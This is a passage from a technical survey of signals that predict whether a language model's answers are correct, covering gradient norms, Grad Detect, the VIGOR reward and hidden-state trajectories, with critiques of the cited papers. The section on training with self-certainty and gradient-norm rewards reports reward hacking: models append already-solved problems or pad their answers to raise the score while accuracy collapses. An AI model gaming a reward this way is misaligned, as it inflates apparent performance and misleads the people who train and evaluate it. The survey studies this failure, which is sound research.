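The gradient norm performs close to chance on both benchmarks. It ties with P(True) on TruthfulQA and falls far behind it on TriviaQA, and $p(1-p)$ beats it on both. The squared gradient norm for a single token contains $p(1-p)$, squared and multiplied by the sensitivity of the logit margin. In this experiment, the extra factors made the score a worse predictor of correctness. They may still contain useful information, since adding the gradient norm to $p(1-p)$ raised the TruthfulQA result to 0.63.

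The absolute numbers are low for every method, and semantic entropy did much better in Hajji and colleagues' experiments. The models, the grading and the compression may all have made this test harder, so comparisons within the table are more reliable than comparisons with other experiments.

Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimates work better on TruthfulQA because it sets popular misconceptions against true answers, whereas TriviaQA tests memorized facts. The gradient norm alone doesn't consistently show this pattern across models. Phi-4 fits it, with 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA, but Llama 2 shows the opposite, with 0.51 and 0.60. Grünefeld and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between the gradient norm and P(True), about −0.2, which they took as evidence that the two capture different information. But a score that barely predicts correctness would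 also correlate weakly with one that does predict it, so the correlation is little evidence that the difference is useful.

Speed is the method's clearest advantage. On one H100 graphics processor, the backward pass took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, while methods that sample five or ten additional answers took 3 to 11 seconds. Grünefeld and colleagues report a speedup of 46 to 107 times. But the simpler score $p(1-p)$, which outperformed the gradient norm, is faster still because it needs neither extra samples nor a backward pass.

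Gradient size also failed to transfer between models as a measure of uncertainty. A classifier trained on the gradient norms of three models and tested on the fourth had average AUROCs of 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Dividing by the squared length of the parameter vector, to put the models on a common scale, didn't help. The paper attributes the failure partly to the unknown constant $\sigma^2$, which differs from model to model.

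A difference in scale can't be the whole explanation. With a single input, logistic regression learns only a threshold and a direction, and AUROC ignores the threshold, so an AUROC below 0.5 on the fourth model means the direction was wrong. Phi-4 scored 0.37 on TruthfulQA, which is 1 minus the 0.63 it reached with its own classifier. Either a large gradient norm has opposite meanings in different models, or pooling three models with different scales and accuracies led the classifier to tell the models apart instead of detecting errors. In both cases, using the score on a new model requires labeled answers from that model to determine whether a large norm indicates an error.

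### Settled and wrong

A model can have low epistemic uncertainty about an answer and still be wrong. TruthfulQA includes the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and a popular false answer is that they grow in your stomach. If the training text repeats that claim often enough, almost every plausible setting of the parameters will give it a high probability. If they all give it 0.98, the epistemic variance is zero and the aleatoric term is only 0.02. The method would then rate the answer as safe, even with unlimited computing power and the true covariance matrix, because more training on the same text would not change the answer.

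The approximation can also miss confident errors. In the three-token example, the output part of the squared gradient norm is 0.069 for a token with probability 0.7 and 0.0006 for one with probability 0.98. A confident wrong answer can therefore score about 120 times lower than a less confident correct one, unless the deeper layers' contribution offsets the difference. The wrong but predictable total of 25 in trace B of the sodas problem would also tend to have a small gradient.

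Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues found signs that gradient size is related to whether a reasoning trace ends in a correct answer. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, with one trace per question. At every token, they computed the squared gradient norm twice, once for the next token of the trace and once for the model's final answer. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the next-token norm was mostly higher and the final-answer norm was lower. They interpret this as the model taking poorly supported steps toward an answer close to what it saw in training.

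Output confidence alone doesn't explain the second finding. Their $p(1-p)$ measure for the final answer was generally higher when the answer was wrong, so the output part of the gradient should have been higher too. The difference could come from the deeper layers, which would support their interpretation, or from length. For three of the models, the "answer" was everything after the last paragraph break, and averaging over a longer passage can reduce the squared norm. Comparing answers of equal length would help decide between these explanations.

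To test how well the gradient norm predicts correctness by itself, they summarized its course over each trace in five numbers: its average in the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression on these numbers gave the following AUROCs, with the same treatment of token entropy for comparison:

| Model | GSM8K, gradient | GSM8K, entropy | ProntoQA, gradient | ProntoQA, entropy |
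|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

On GSM8K, the gradient norm did better than entropy for three models and worse for two. On ProntoQA, it did worse for all five and was close to guessing for four. The GSM8K results are much better than those on TriviaQA, but they come from a trained probe with five inputs that follows the whole trace, while the TriviaQA results use a single number for a finished answer. The gradient norms for the final answer, summarized in the same way, reached only 0.57 to 0.68 on GSM8K.

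One of their examples shows how hard it is to locate an error from such a curve. Qwen3 had to say how much more likely a dice event with a probability of 50 percent was than one with a probability of 25 percent. It considered both the difference and the ratio, chose the ratio, and answered 200 percent, but the labeled answer was 25. When it committed to the ratio, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the signal also had many other peaks, and the largest were at the opening of the trace and at the heading before the final answer. The mistake was a choice between two readings of an ambiguous question, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to a gap in the model's knowledge.

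## Gradients as a test of answers and as a training reward

Gradient norms have worked better for comparing several answers to one mathematics problem than for judging single answers to trivia questions. In the most direct test, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem. The answer with the smallest norm was correct 70.5 percent of the time, and the one with the largest norm 52.7 percent. In the same study, training models to write answers with small norms raised accuracy about as much as training with labeled answers did. But the output layer's gradient alone worked almost as well as the full gradient, which suggests most of the useful information in the norm is the model's confidence in its output. Training a model to raise its own confidence often reduces its accuracy after an initial gain.

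### Correct and irrelevant responses

Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, gave ten open models questions with ready-made responses and computed the gradient of the training loss, without updating the models. They did this separately for the four matrices in each attention block that produce the queries, keys, values and output. The gradient for a matrix is itself a matrix $G$, and they measured it by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

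$$\lVert G \rVert_* = \sum_j \sigma_j$$

The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a gradient has singular values 5 and 0, both its ordinary norm and its nuclear norm are 5. If it has singular values 4 and 3, its ordinary norm is still 5, but its nuclear norm is 7. For the same ordinary norm, the nuclear norm is larger when the gradient is spread over several directions.

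They call a response fast thinking if it gives only the answer, and slow thinking if it includes a detailed reasoning trace, which they had GPT-4o write. They also made irrelevant versions of both. For fast thinking, they gave each question a wrong answer taken from another question. For slow thinking, they cut the traces into sentences and shuffled them across the whole dataset, so each sentence was intact but the traces made no sense.

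With Qwen2-1.5B, the nuclear norm of the gradients for the value matrices was on average 81 percent higher for the shuffled traces than for correct ones on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 47 percent higher on ECQA, a set of everyday questions. When the response was only an answer, the norms for correct and wrong answers differed by less than 1 percent. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that a model cannot connect a question to its answer unless the steps are written out.

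The result for traces is weaker evidence than it looks. A shuffled trace jumps from one problem to another, so almost every sentence is improbable given the one before it, and low token probabilities alone would enlarge the gradient. The wrong answers were more like real errors, but they did not change the gradient.

They also tried passages from Wikipedia. Correct and nonsense passages produced almost identical gradients, so the norm did not help judge correctness on knowledge tasks. But passages about rarely viewed subjects produced much larger gradients than passages about popular ones. The norm therefore seemed to reflect how familiar the subject was rather than whether the text was true, which fits the near-chance results that Grünefeld and colleagues later got on TriviaQA.

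### Gradients toward two fixed replies

A gradient also has a direction, and Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, used only that. They append a fixed reply to each question, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the gradient of the loss on that reply for one feed-forward matrix in every layer. They first do this for labeled questions that the model had answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. Averaging the gradients within each class gives a reference gradient $\bar g_c$ for every layer. For a new question with gradient $g$, they compute the cosine similarity with each reference:

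$$s_c = \frac{g \cdot \bar g_c}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \bar g_c \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A small transformer trained on labeled questions predicts the class from the similarities in all the layers.

Dividing by the two lengths removes the size of the gradient. When only two tokens are plausible, it also removes output confidence, because the factor $1 - p_1$ multiplies the whole gradient and cancels. The division leaves the relative influence of the different parameters on the reply.

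Across four question sets and eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Grad Detect separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86. It was 94 to 99 percent accurate at predicting whether the model would answer at all. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC for correctness was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for the highest token probability.

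The comparison gives Grad Detect an advantage, because those two competitors use no labeled examples. The only other trained method was a probe on the last layer's hidden states, which reached 0.76. Hidden-state probes averaged 0.87 in the HeadEntropy experiment, though with different models and a different mix of questions. Kamat and colleagues also mention only a reference half and a training half of their data, so it is unclear how they kept the test questions separate.

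Grad Detect computes the gradient from the question and the fixed reply, and uses the model's generated answer only for the labels. It therefore predicts whether a model will succeed on a question, as van Dijk's probe on prompt attention did. It cannot inspect a generation path, so it would give all five traces of the sodas problem the same score and miss the stray 3 in trace B. Its score could still help someone decide which questions to send to a stronger model.

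The abstract also states that the final five layers "concentrate over 97% of the discriminative gradient signal". The paper's own ablation doesn't support this. These are the accuracies on TriviaQA, in percent, for four of the eleven models:

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-10B | Gemma-3-12B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 73.2 |
| Last five | 75.1 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 72.1 |
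| First five | 74.0 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 71.0 |

The last five layers keep about 98 to 99 percent of the full accuracy, and the first five keep about 97 percent. The classes are balanced, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last five layers keep 96 percent of the improvement over guessing, and the first five keep 92 percent. Across all eleven models, the first five trail the last five by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The same information is available almost everywhere in the network. Computing gradients for only a few layers is therefore a reasonable way to save time, but the result doesn't show where errors originate.

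### Scoring an answer by its gradient norm

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, returned to the size of the gradient and applied it to complete answers. Their method, VIGOR, feeds a finished answer $y$ of $T$ tokens back through the model that wrote it. It computes the average loss, treating the model's own tokens as correct, and takes the norm of its gradient with respect to all the parameters:

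$$\ell(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta), \qquad S(x,y) = -\sqrt{T}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y) \rVert$$

Because of the minus sign, an answer with a small gradient gets a high score. Wen and colleagues reason that training on such an answer would hardly change the model, so the answer fits what the model has already learned. VIGOR's gradient tends to be large for very improbable tokens, whereas Grünefeld and colleagues' gradient of the mean probability is small for them.

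The factor $\sqrt{T}$ corrects for length. As in Grünefeld and colleagues' method, averaging favors longer answers because the tokens' gradients partly cancel. If they were equally long and at right angles to one another, the norm would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Wen and colleagues grouped the answers from training by length and found almost exactly this relationship:

| Tokens in the answer | Gradient norm | Norm times $\sqrt{T}$ |
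|---|---|---|
| 250 | 180 | 2,850 |
| 500 | 130 | 2,910 |
| 750 | 105 | 2,880 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 2,840 |

Li, Li and Zhou found no effect of length when they compared Wikipedia passages of three lengths, possibly because they used the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. If each of $T$ positions adds a singular value of $1/T$ in its own direction, the ordinary norm is $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the nuclear norm is 1 whatever the length.

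The correction makes the score neutral on average for the kind of answers the model was already writing, but it doesn't remove the advantage of padding. Suppose the typical 250-token answer, with a norm of 180, gains 750 tokens so predictable that their gradients are practically zero. The average gradient falls to a quarter of its size, 45, and multiplying by $\sqrt{1000}$ gives about 1,420. This is half the original value, so the padded answer would get a much better score.

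### Ranking eight attempts at one problem

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether the score can rank attempts at the same question. During training on the MATH benchmark's problems, they had Qwen2.5-3B write eight answers to each problem, ranked them by the corrected norm, and computed the accuracy at each rank over all problems:

| Rank by gradient norm | Correct after 10 updates | Correct after 20 updates |
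|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| 5 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| 6 | 60.7% | 66.0% |
| 7 | 55.3% | 65.0% |
| 8 (largest) | 52.7% | 63.4% |

Accuracy falls at every step down the ranking in both columns. All eight answers in a group are to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot produce this pattern. The result is the clearest evidence so far that a gradient norm can help choose between attempts, although it comes from one small model on one kind of problem.

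The benefit is moderate. After 10 updates, a random choice among the eight answers would be correct 63.6 percent of the time, and choosing the one with the smallest norm adds 7 points. After 20 updates, it adds 4.5 points. The score is also better at finding bad answers than at finding the best one. After 10 updates, accuracy drops by only 4.4 points from the first rank to the fifth, then by 13.4 points from the fifth to the eighth. The low-ranked answers may include some that are garbled or reached the 1,024-token limit, which simpler checks could also catch.

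The gap between the first and last rank halved in ten updates, from 17.8 to 8.9 points. Wen and colleagues expected this because the model was improving overall, and most of the change came from improvement in the lowest-ranked answers. But the smaller gap also means that the score became less informative as training went on. Wen and colleagues did not rank the same answers by mean log-probability or self-certainty, so the test doesn't show whether the gradient provides any information beyond output confidence.

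### The score as a reward

Reinforcement learning normally requires a way to check answers. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer receives a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

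The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative $A_i$. A penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

VIGOR replaces the labels with its score. For each problem, it performs the following steps:

1. Sample eight answers from the current model.
2. Compute the gradient norm for each answer with a separate backward pass, and multiply it by $\sqrt{T}$.
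3. Rank the answers and convert the ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from −1 for the largest norm to +1 for the smallest.
4. Compute $A_i$ from these rewards and update the model as usual.

The method treats the rewards as fixed numbers, so it doesn't differentiate the gradient norm. Ranking prevents a few extreme norms from dominating an update, but it also always gives four of the eight answers a positive reward, even if all eight are wrong. With labels, training would not favor any answer in a group of eight wrong ones.

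The main competitor was INTUITOR, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It uses GRPO with self-certainty as the reward, so its signal is output confidence. Wen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH problems and reported average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics and two code benchmarks:

| Reward | 3B, mathematics | 3B, code | 7B, mathematics | 7B, code |
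|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.3 | 17.0 | 42.6 | 9.7 |
| Labeled answers | 59.2 | 22.7 | 67.1 | 31.5 |
| Self-certainty (INTUITOR) | 57.1 | 26.8 | 66.5 | 38.5 |
| Gradient norm (VIGOR) | 59.1 | 28.0 | 69.8 | 40.4 |

VIGOR matched training on labeled answers for the smaller model and beat it for the larger one. Some of the gain probably came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 43 percent of the GSM8K problems, while the smaller model solved 68 percent, so the larger one was evidently failing to present answers in the expected form. Almost any reward that favors orderly answers could correct that. VIGOR also lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, from 36.9 to 32.7 percent. INTUITOR lowered it to 24.5 percent, while training on labels raised it slightly.

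When Wen and colleagues applied the same ranking to INTUITOR's rewards, the larger model's mathematics average with INTUITOR rose from 66.5 to 68.0 percent. Ranking therefore accounts for 1.5 points of VIGOR's 3.3-point lead over INTUITOR, and the choice of signal accounts for the other 1.8.

Without the length correction, the smaller model's answers grew longer and longer, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.08 percent, or one correct answer out of 1,319. It could still do arithmetic, since it solved 60.4 percent of MATH-500, but it had learned to write in a way that made its answers useless on some benchmarks. The larger model lost only 1.5 points in mathematics and improved slightly on code.

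An independent comparison was less favorable to VIGOR. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three small models on MATH and averaged their accuracy over twelve mathematics and science benchmarks. They included TTRL, which rewards answers that agree with the majority of the group:

| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
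|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Gradient norm (VIGOR) | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Self-certainty (INTUITOR) | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Labeled answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

VIGOR made the Llama model worse, barely beat INTUITOR on one Qwen model and trailed it on the other. Majority voting, which needs no access to the model's internals, beat both on all three models. Lu and colleagues were promoting their own rival method, but they reported results for VIGOR and INTUITOR from the point in training where each had its highest validation accuracy, which favors both.

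### How much the output layer explains

Wen and colleagues also tried a version of VIGOR that computes the gradient only for the output matrix. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this version averaged 69.5 percent on mathematics, compared with 69.8 percent for the gradient over all parameters. Training took 2 hours 47 minutes instead of 3 hours 35 minutes.

This result suggests that the norm mostly measures output confidence. As the last-layer formula shows, the norm of a token's gradient for the output matrix is roughly $1 - p_t$ times the length of the last hidden state, which is a rescaled measure of that confidence. If the deeper layers' gradients contained much additional information about which answers are correct, leaving them out should have lowered performance by more than 0.2 points. The experiment covers one model and one training run, and a training result is an indirect measure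 of a signal's quality, but it agrees with what Igoe and colleagues found for image classifiers.

The score is still not the same as mean token probability. If the tokens' gradients $g_t$ are at right angles to one another, then

$$\sqrt{T}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert g_t \rVert^2}$$

so the corrected norm is the root mean square of the token norms, and squaring gives improbable tokens much more influence. In the earlier example of 99 tokens with probability 0.95 and a faulty one with 0.30, the fault hardly changes the mean probability, but it raises the root mean square of $1 - p_t$ from 0.05 to 0.086, an increase of about 70 percent. This may be why the score ranks attempts fairly well, and a formula that uses only token probabilities could have the same property without any gradient.

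### When training weakens the signal

A correlation between a score and correctness describes the answers a model writes before it is trained on the score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for their high scores. If some of those reasons are unrelated to correctness, the model's score can keep rising after its accuracy stops improving.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with self-certainty as the reward, computed with a fixed copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the model began to append an extra problem, already solved, to its answer. Answers suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is averaged over the whole text, so adding highly predictable text raises it.

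They solved this by computing self-certainty with the current model, so that the scorer changes along with the model. Training then remained stable in their experiments. Self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers better after this training than after training on labels, which is evidence that using it as a reward does not necessarily destroy its value as a test of answers, at least for a while.

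Longer runs show that updating the scorer doesn't prevent the problem. When Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with INTUITOR for 198 updates, accuracy rose quickly and then drifted down. The two answers with the highest self-certainty in each group of eight also became less accurate, so the ranking was getting worse. In Lu and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH validation problems fell to zero.

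*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Self-certainty is the same divergence from a uniform distribution that GradNorm uses, so its derivative with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $p_i - 1/V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Increasing self-certainty therefore raises the logits of tokens with above-average probability and lowers the others. With three tokens and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the derivatives are 0.37, −0.13 and −0.23, so every update makes the second token less likely, even if it is the correct one.

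Repeated updates of this kind reduce the entropy of the output, and Zhang and colleagues show that rewards based on token entropy or mean log-probability have the same effect. Their proof makes the simplifying assumption that the logits can be adjusted freely. For self-certainty, it also differentiates the reward directly, whereas INTUITOR only uses the reward to weight sampled answers. But they also measured entropy during training, and it fell steadily with all three rewards.

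Making the most probable answer more probable helps when that answer is usually right. It also helps if the model knows the answer but often fails to deliver it. Zhang and colleagues trained several models with self-certainty as the reward and measured accuracy on MATH-500, in percent:

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
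| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the early gain was almost entirely a matter of format. At the start, it reached the right answer on 291 problems, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format and did not count. After 20 updates it reached the right answer on 289 problems, only one of them in the wrong format. After 40 updates, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

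One problem shows how such training can help and then harm. Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$. The correct answer is $-13x + 3$. Before training, the model found the remainder but kept questioning whether its form was acceptable until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates with the token-entropy reward, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 updates, it reduced every power of $x$ correctly but added $5x + 7x - 12x - 8x - 5x$ to get $-5x$, and gave the wrong answer without checking. Words such as "wait", "but" and "check" had become less frequent in most of the models, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this decline first stops the model from doubting correct answers and later stops it from catching mistakes.

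Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained extensively on mathematics, kept improving throughout the 80 updates. The instruction-trained model, whose output had lower entropy to begin with, declined from the start. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the same rise and fall for rewards of this type and attributes it to the sharpening of the model's initial distribution. On this account, the reward makes the model's already likely answers even more likely, so the outcome depends on how often those answers are correct.

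Wen and colleagues found no such decline with VIGOR over 198 updates. They suggest that a norm over billions of parameters is harder to exploit than a score based on next-token probabilities. Two of their own results cast doubt on this explanation. The output-layer version performed almost as well with far fewer parameters, and the version without the length correction was easy to exploit. The VIGOR model's text was also about as repetitive as the INTUITOR model's and more repetitive than that of the model trained on labels, as one would expect if predictable padding still raises the reward.

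Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but knowing when to stop requires labeled problems, which these methods are supposed to make unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues limited training on self-certainty to a single pass. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems once with INTUITOR and then once with labels. The model reached 67.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 64.4 percent after two passes with labels.

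## Size and movement of the hidden states

The hidden states, the vectors that a model updates at every layer for every token, are a third family of signals. Researchers usually compare attention and gradient scores with them. In the studies that introduced scores based on the size or movement of these vectors, the scores predicted correct answers better than output confidence did. But some of those studies used weak measures of output confidence, and adding hidden states to fuller measures of the output has improved error detection only slightly.

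The hidden states form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. A score can measure how the hidden state for one token changes from layer to layer, which describes how the model arrives at a single prediction. It can also measure how the hidden state at one layer changes from token to token, which describes how the model's state develops as it reasons. Researchers call both of these trajectories, but correct answers tend to take a more roundabout path through the layers and a more direct one through the text.

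### From layer to layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. This gives one vector per layer, from $h_0$ (the embeddings) to $h_L$ (the last layer). For each step they measure the distance moved and the angle turned:

$$M_l = \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert, \qquad A_l = \arccos\frac{h_{l+1} \cdot h_l}{\lVert h_{l+1} \rVert \, \lVert h_l \rVert}$$

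Their first score, CoE-R, divides each quantity by its value for the direct jump from $h_0$ to $h_L$ and subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A_l}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

The signs come from an experiment with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, in which correct answers travelled further than incorrect ones, relative to the direct distance, and turned less. The second score, CoE-C, treats each step as a complex number with length $M_l$ and angle $A_l$, and takes the length of the average:

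$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\, e^{iA_l}\right|$$

Wang and colleagues tested both on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs:

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
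| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The scores consistently outperform entropy and take only milliseconds to compute. With Qwen2-7B, their advantage was larger on the harder datasets, MATH and TheoremQA, than on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

The angle contributes less to CoE-C than the design suggests. The score depends on how much the angles differ from each other, not on how large they are, because adding the same amount to every angle rotates the whole sum without changing its length. Two steps of length 2 score 2 whether both angles are 10 degrees or both are 80 degrees, but 1.64 if one is 10 and the other 80. The ablation results on mathematics are consistent with this limited role. Distance alone reached 0.745 with Llama3-8B and 0.757 with Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.731 and 0.767 for CoE-C.

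The angle term in CoE-R can make the score less accurate. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, which means that wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. Distance alone reached 0.75 on the same answers, so the angle term must have shifted scores in the wrong direction for this model. Detecting such a reversal requires labeled answers.

A later method, GeoR, adapts the idea to models that write long reasoning traces. According to *The Geometry of Reasoning*, it also measures how the layer-to-layer changes vary and adjusts the result for the difficulty of the question. It beat earlier scores on eight models and seven benchmarks.

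### From token to token

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, follow the text instead. They cut a reasoning trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each segment, separately for every layer. With $N$ segments, a layer's path runs through the points $\tilde h^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde h^{(N)}$. The overall displacement is $u = \tilde h^{(N)} - \tilde h^{(1)}$, and the steps are $v^{(n)} = \tilde h^{(n)} - \tilde h^{(n-1)}$. The three signals are

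$$\text{Net} = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N} \lVert v^{(n)} \rVert, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \frac{v^{(n)} \cdot u}{\lVert v^{(n)} \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

each averaged over the layers. Net change measures how far the model's state ends up from where it started, cumulative change measures the distance it covered on the way, and aligned change measures how consistently the steps pointed toward the final state.

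Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Take a path from (0, 0) through (3, 0) to (3, 4). The displacement has length 5, so net change is 5/3, or 1.67. The steps have lengths 3 and 4, so cumulative change is 7. Their cosines with the displacement are 0.6 and 0.8, so aligned change is 0.7. Other paths between the same two endpoints compare as follows:

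| Path | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1.5, 2), (3, 4) | 1.67 | 5 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) | 1.67 | 7 | 0.70 |
| (0, 0), (−3, 4), (3, 4) | 1.67 | 11 | 0.44 |
| (0, 0), (3, 4), (0, 0), (3, 4) | 1.25 | 15 | 0.33 |

Vilas and colleagues tested three models with about 14 billion parameters each: a distilled DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3. Each model wrote five traces per question on 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, and 180 puzzles about finding the shortest route through 6 to 13 points. Correct traces had larger net change (AUROC 0.71), larger aligned change (0.73) and smaller cumulative change (0.74 with the sign reversed). Layer-to-layer distance and angle, adapted from Chain-of-Embedding, had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.67, which varied much more between models and tasks.

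Trace length could explain part of this result. If the fourth path in the table had stopped after its first step, its net change would have been 2.5, its cumulative change 5 and its aligned change 1, all better than its scores for the full path. A state that moves back and forth scores worse the longer it continues, and models often write longer traces for questions they get wrong. The test compared these measures with layer-to-layer change and output confidence, but not with the number of tokens.

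The measurements on unfinished traces are better evidence, because all traces still running at a given point in the text have the same number of segments. Net and cumulative change passed an AUROC of 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. Net change was the better early signal on GPQA and AIME, and cumulative change was better on the route puzzles. Aligned change doesn't work early, because it compares each step with a final state the model has not reached yet. So the signals contain some information apart from length, though less than the figures for finished traces suggest.

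### Savings in answer selection

To save computation, Vilas and colleagues generated traces one at a time and accepted the first whose signal passed a threshold. If none of five passed, they took a majority vote. The signals need no training, but the threshold does need some labeled questions. The table compares a five-trace majority vote with a weighted combination of the three signals, with accuracy in percent and the tokens saved in brackets:

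| Model | GPQA | AIME 2025 | Route puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 59.9 → 61.8 (47%) | 56.7 → 61.9 (44%) | 27.5 → 30.1 (70%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.2 → 69.6 (16%) | 80.0 → 82.6 (29%) | 41.3 → 43.8 (51%) |
| Qwen3 | 64.0 → 63.7 (53%) | 70.0 → 80.9 (60%) | 36.3 → 36.0 (48%) |

Over all the signals, the method used 48 percent fewer tokens than majority voting and was 2.64 points more accurate. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the savings, because most of it comes from AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. The two methods also appear to have been tested on different sets of AIME problems. The majority-vote percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, while nearly all the others fit an average over three test sets of 21.

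Always picking the shortest of the five traces was on average 1.4 points less accurate than majority voting, so length alone is a poor guide to the best attempt. But that rule requires generating all five traces. A closer comparison would accept the first trace shorter than a threshold, with the threshold chosen on the same labeled questions.

In a second experiment, the model started five traces in parallel. After 2,000 tokens, a small classifier trained on the signals at that point chose one trace to continue, and the other four stopped. This used 61 percent fewer tokens than finishing all five, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with majority voting. Finishing one trace chosen at random would save at least as many tokens, so the benefit of the signals is the difference in accuracy between the classifier's choice and a random one. The comparison with majority voting doesn't isolate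 that difference.

### The length of the vector

Measuring movement requires at least two hidden states, but a single hidden state has a length, its norm $\lVert h \rVert$. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes this length as a measure of how intensely a model is reasoning. The researchers began with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. For each layer, they selected the features that were most active when the model wrote a reasoning trace and least active when it answered directly.

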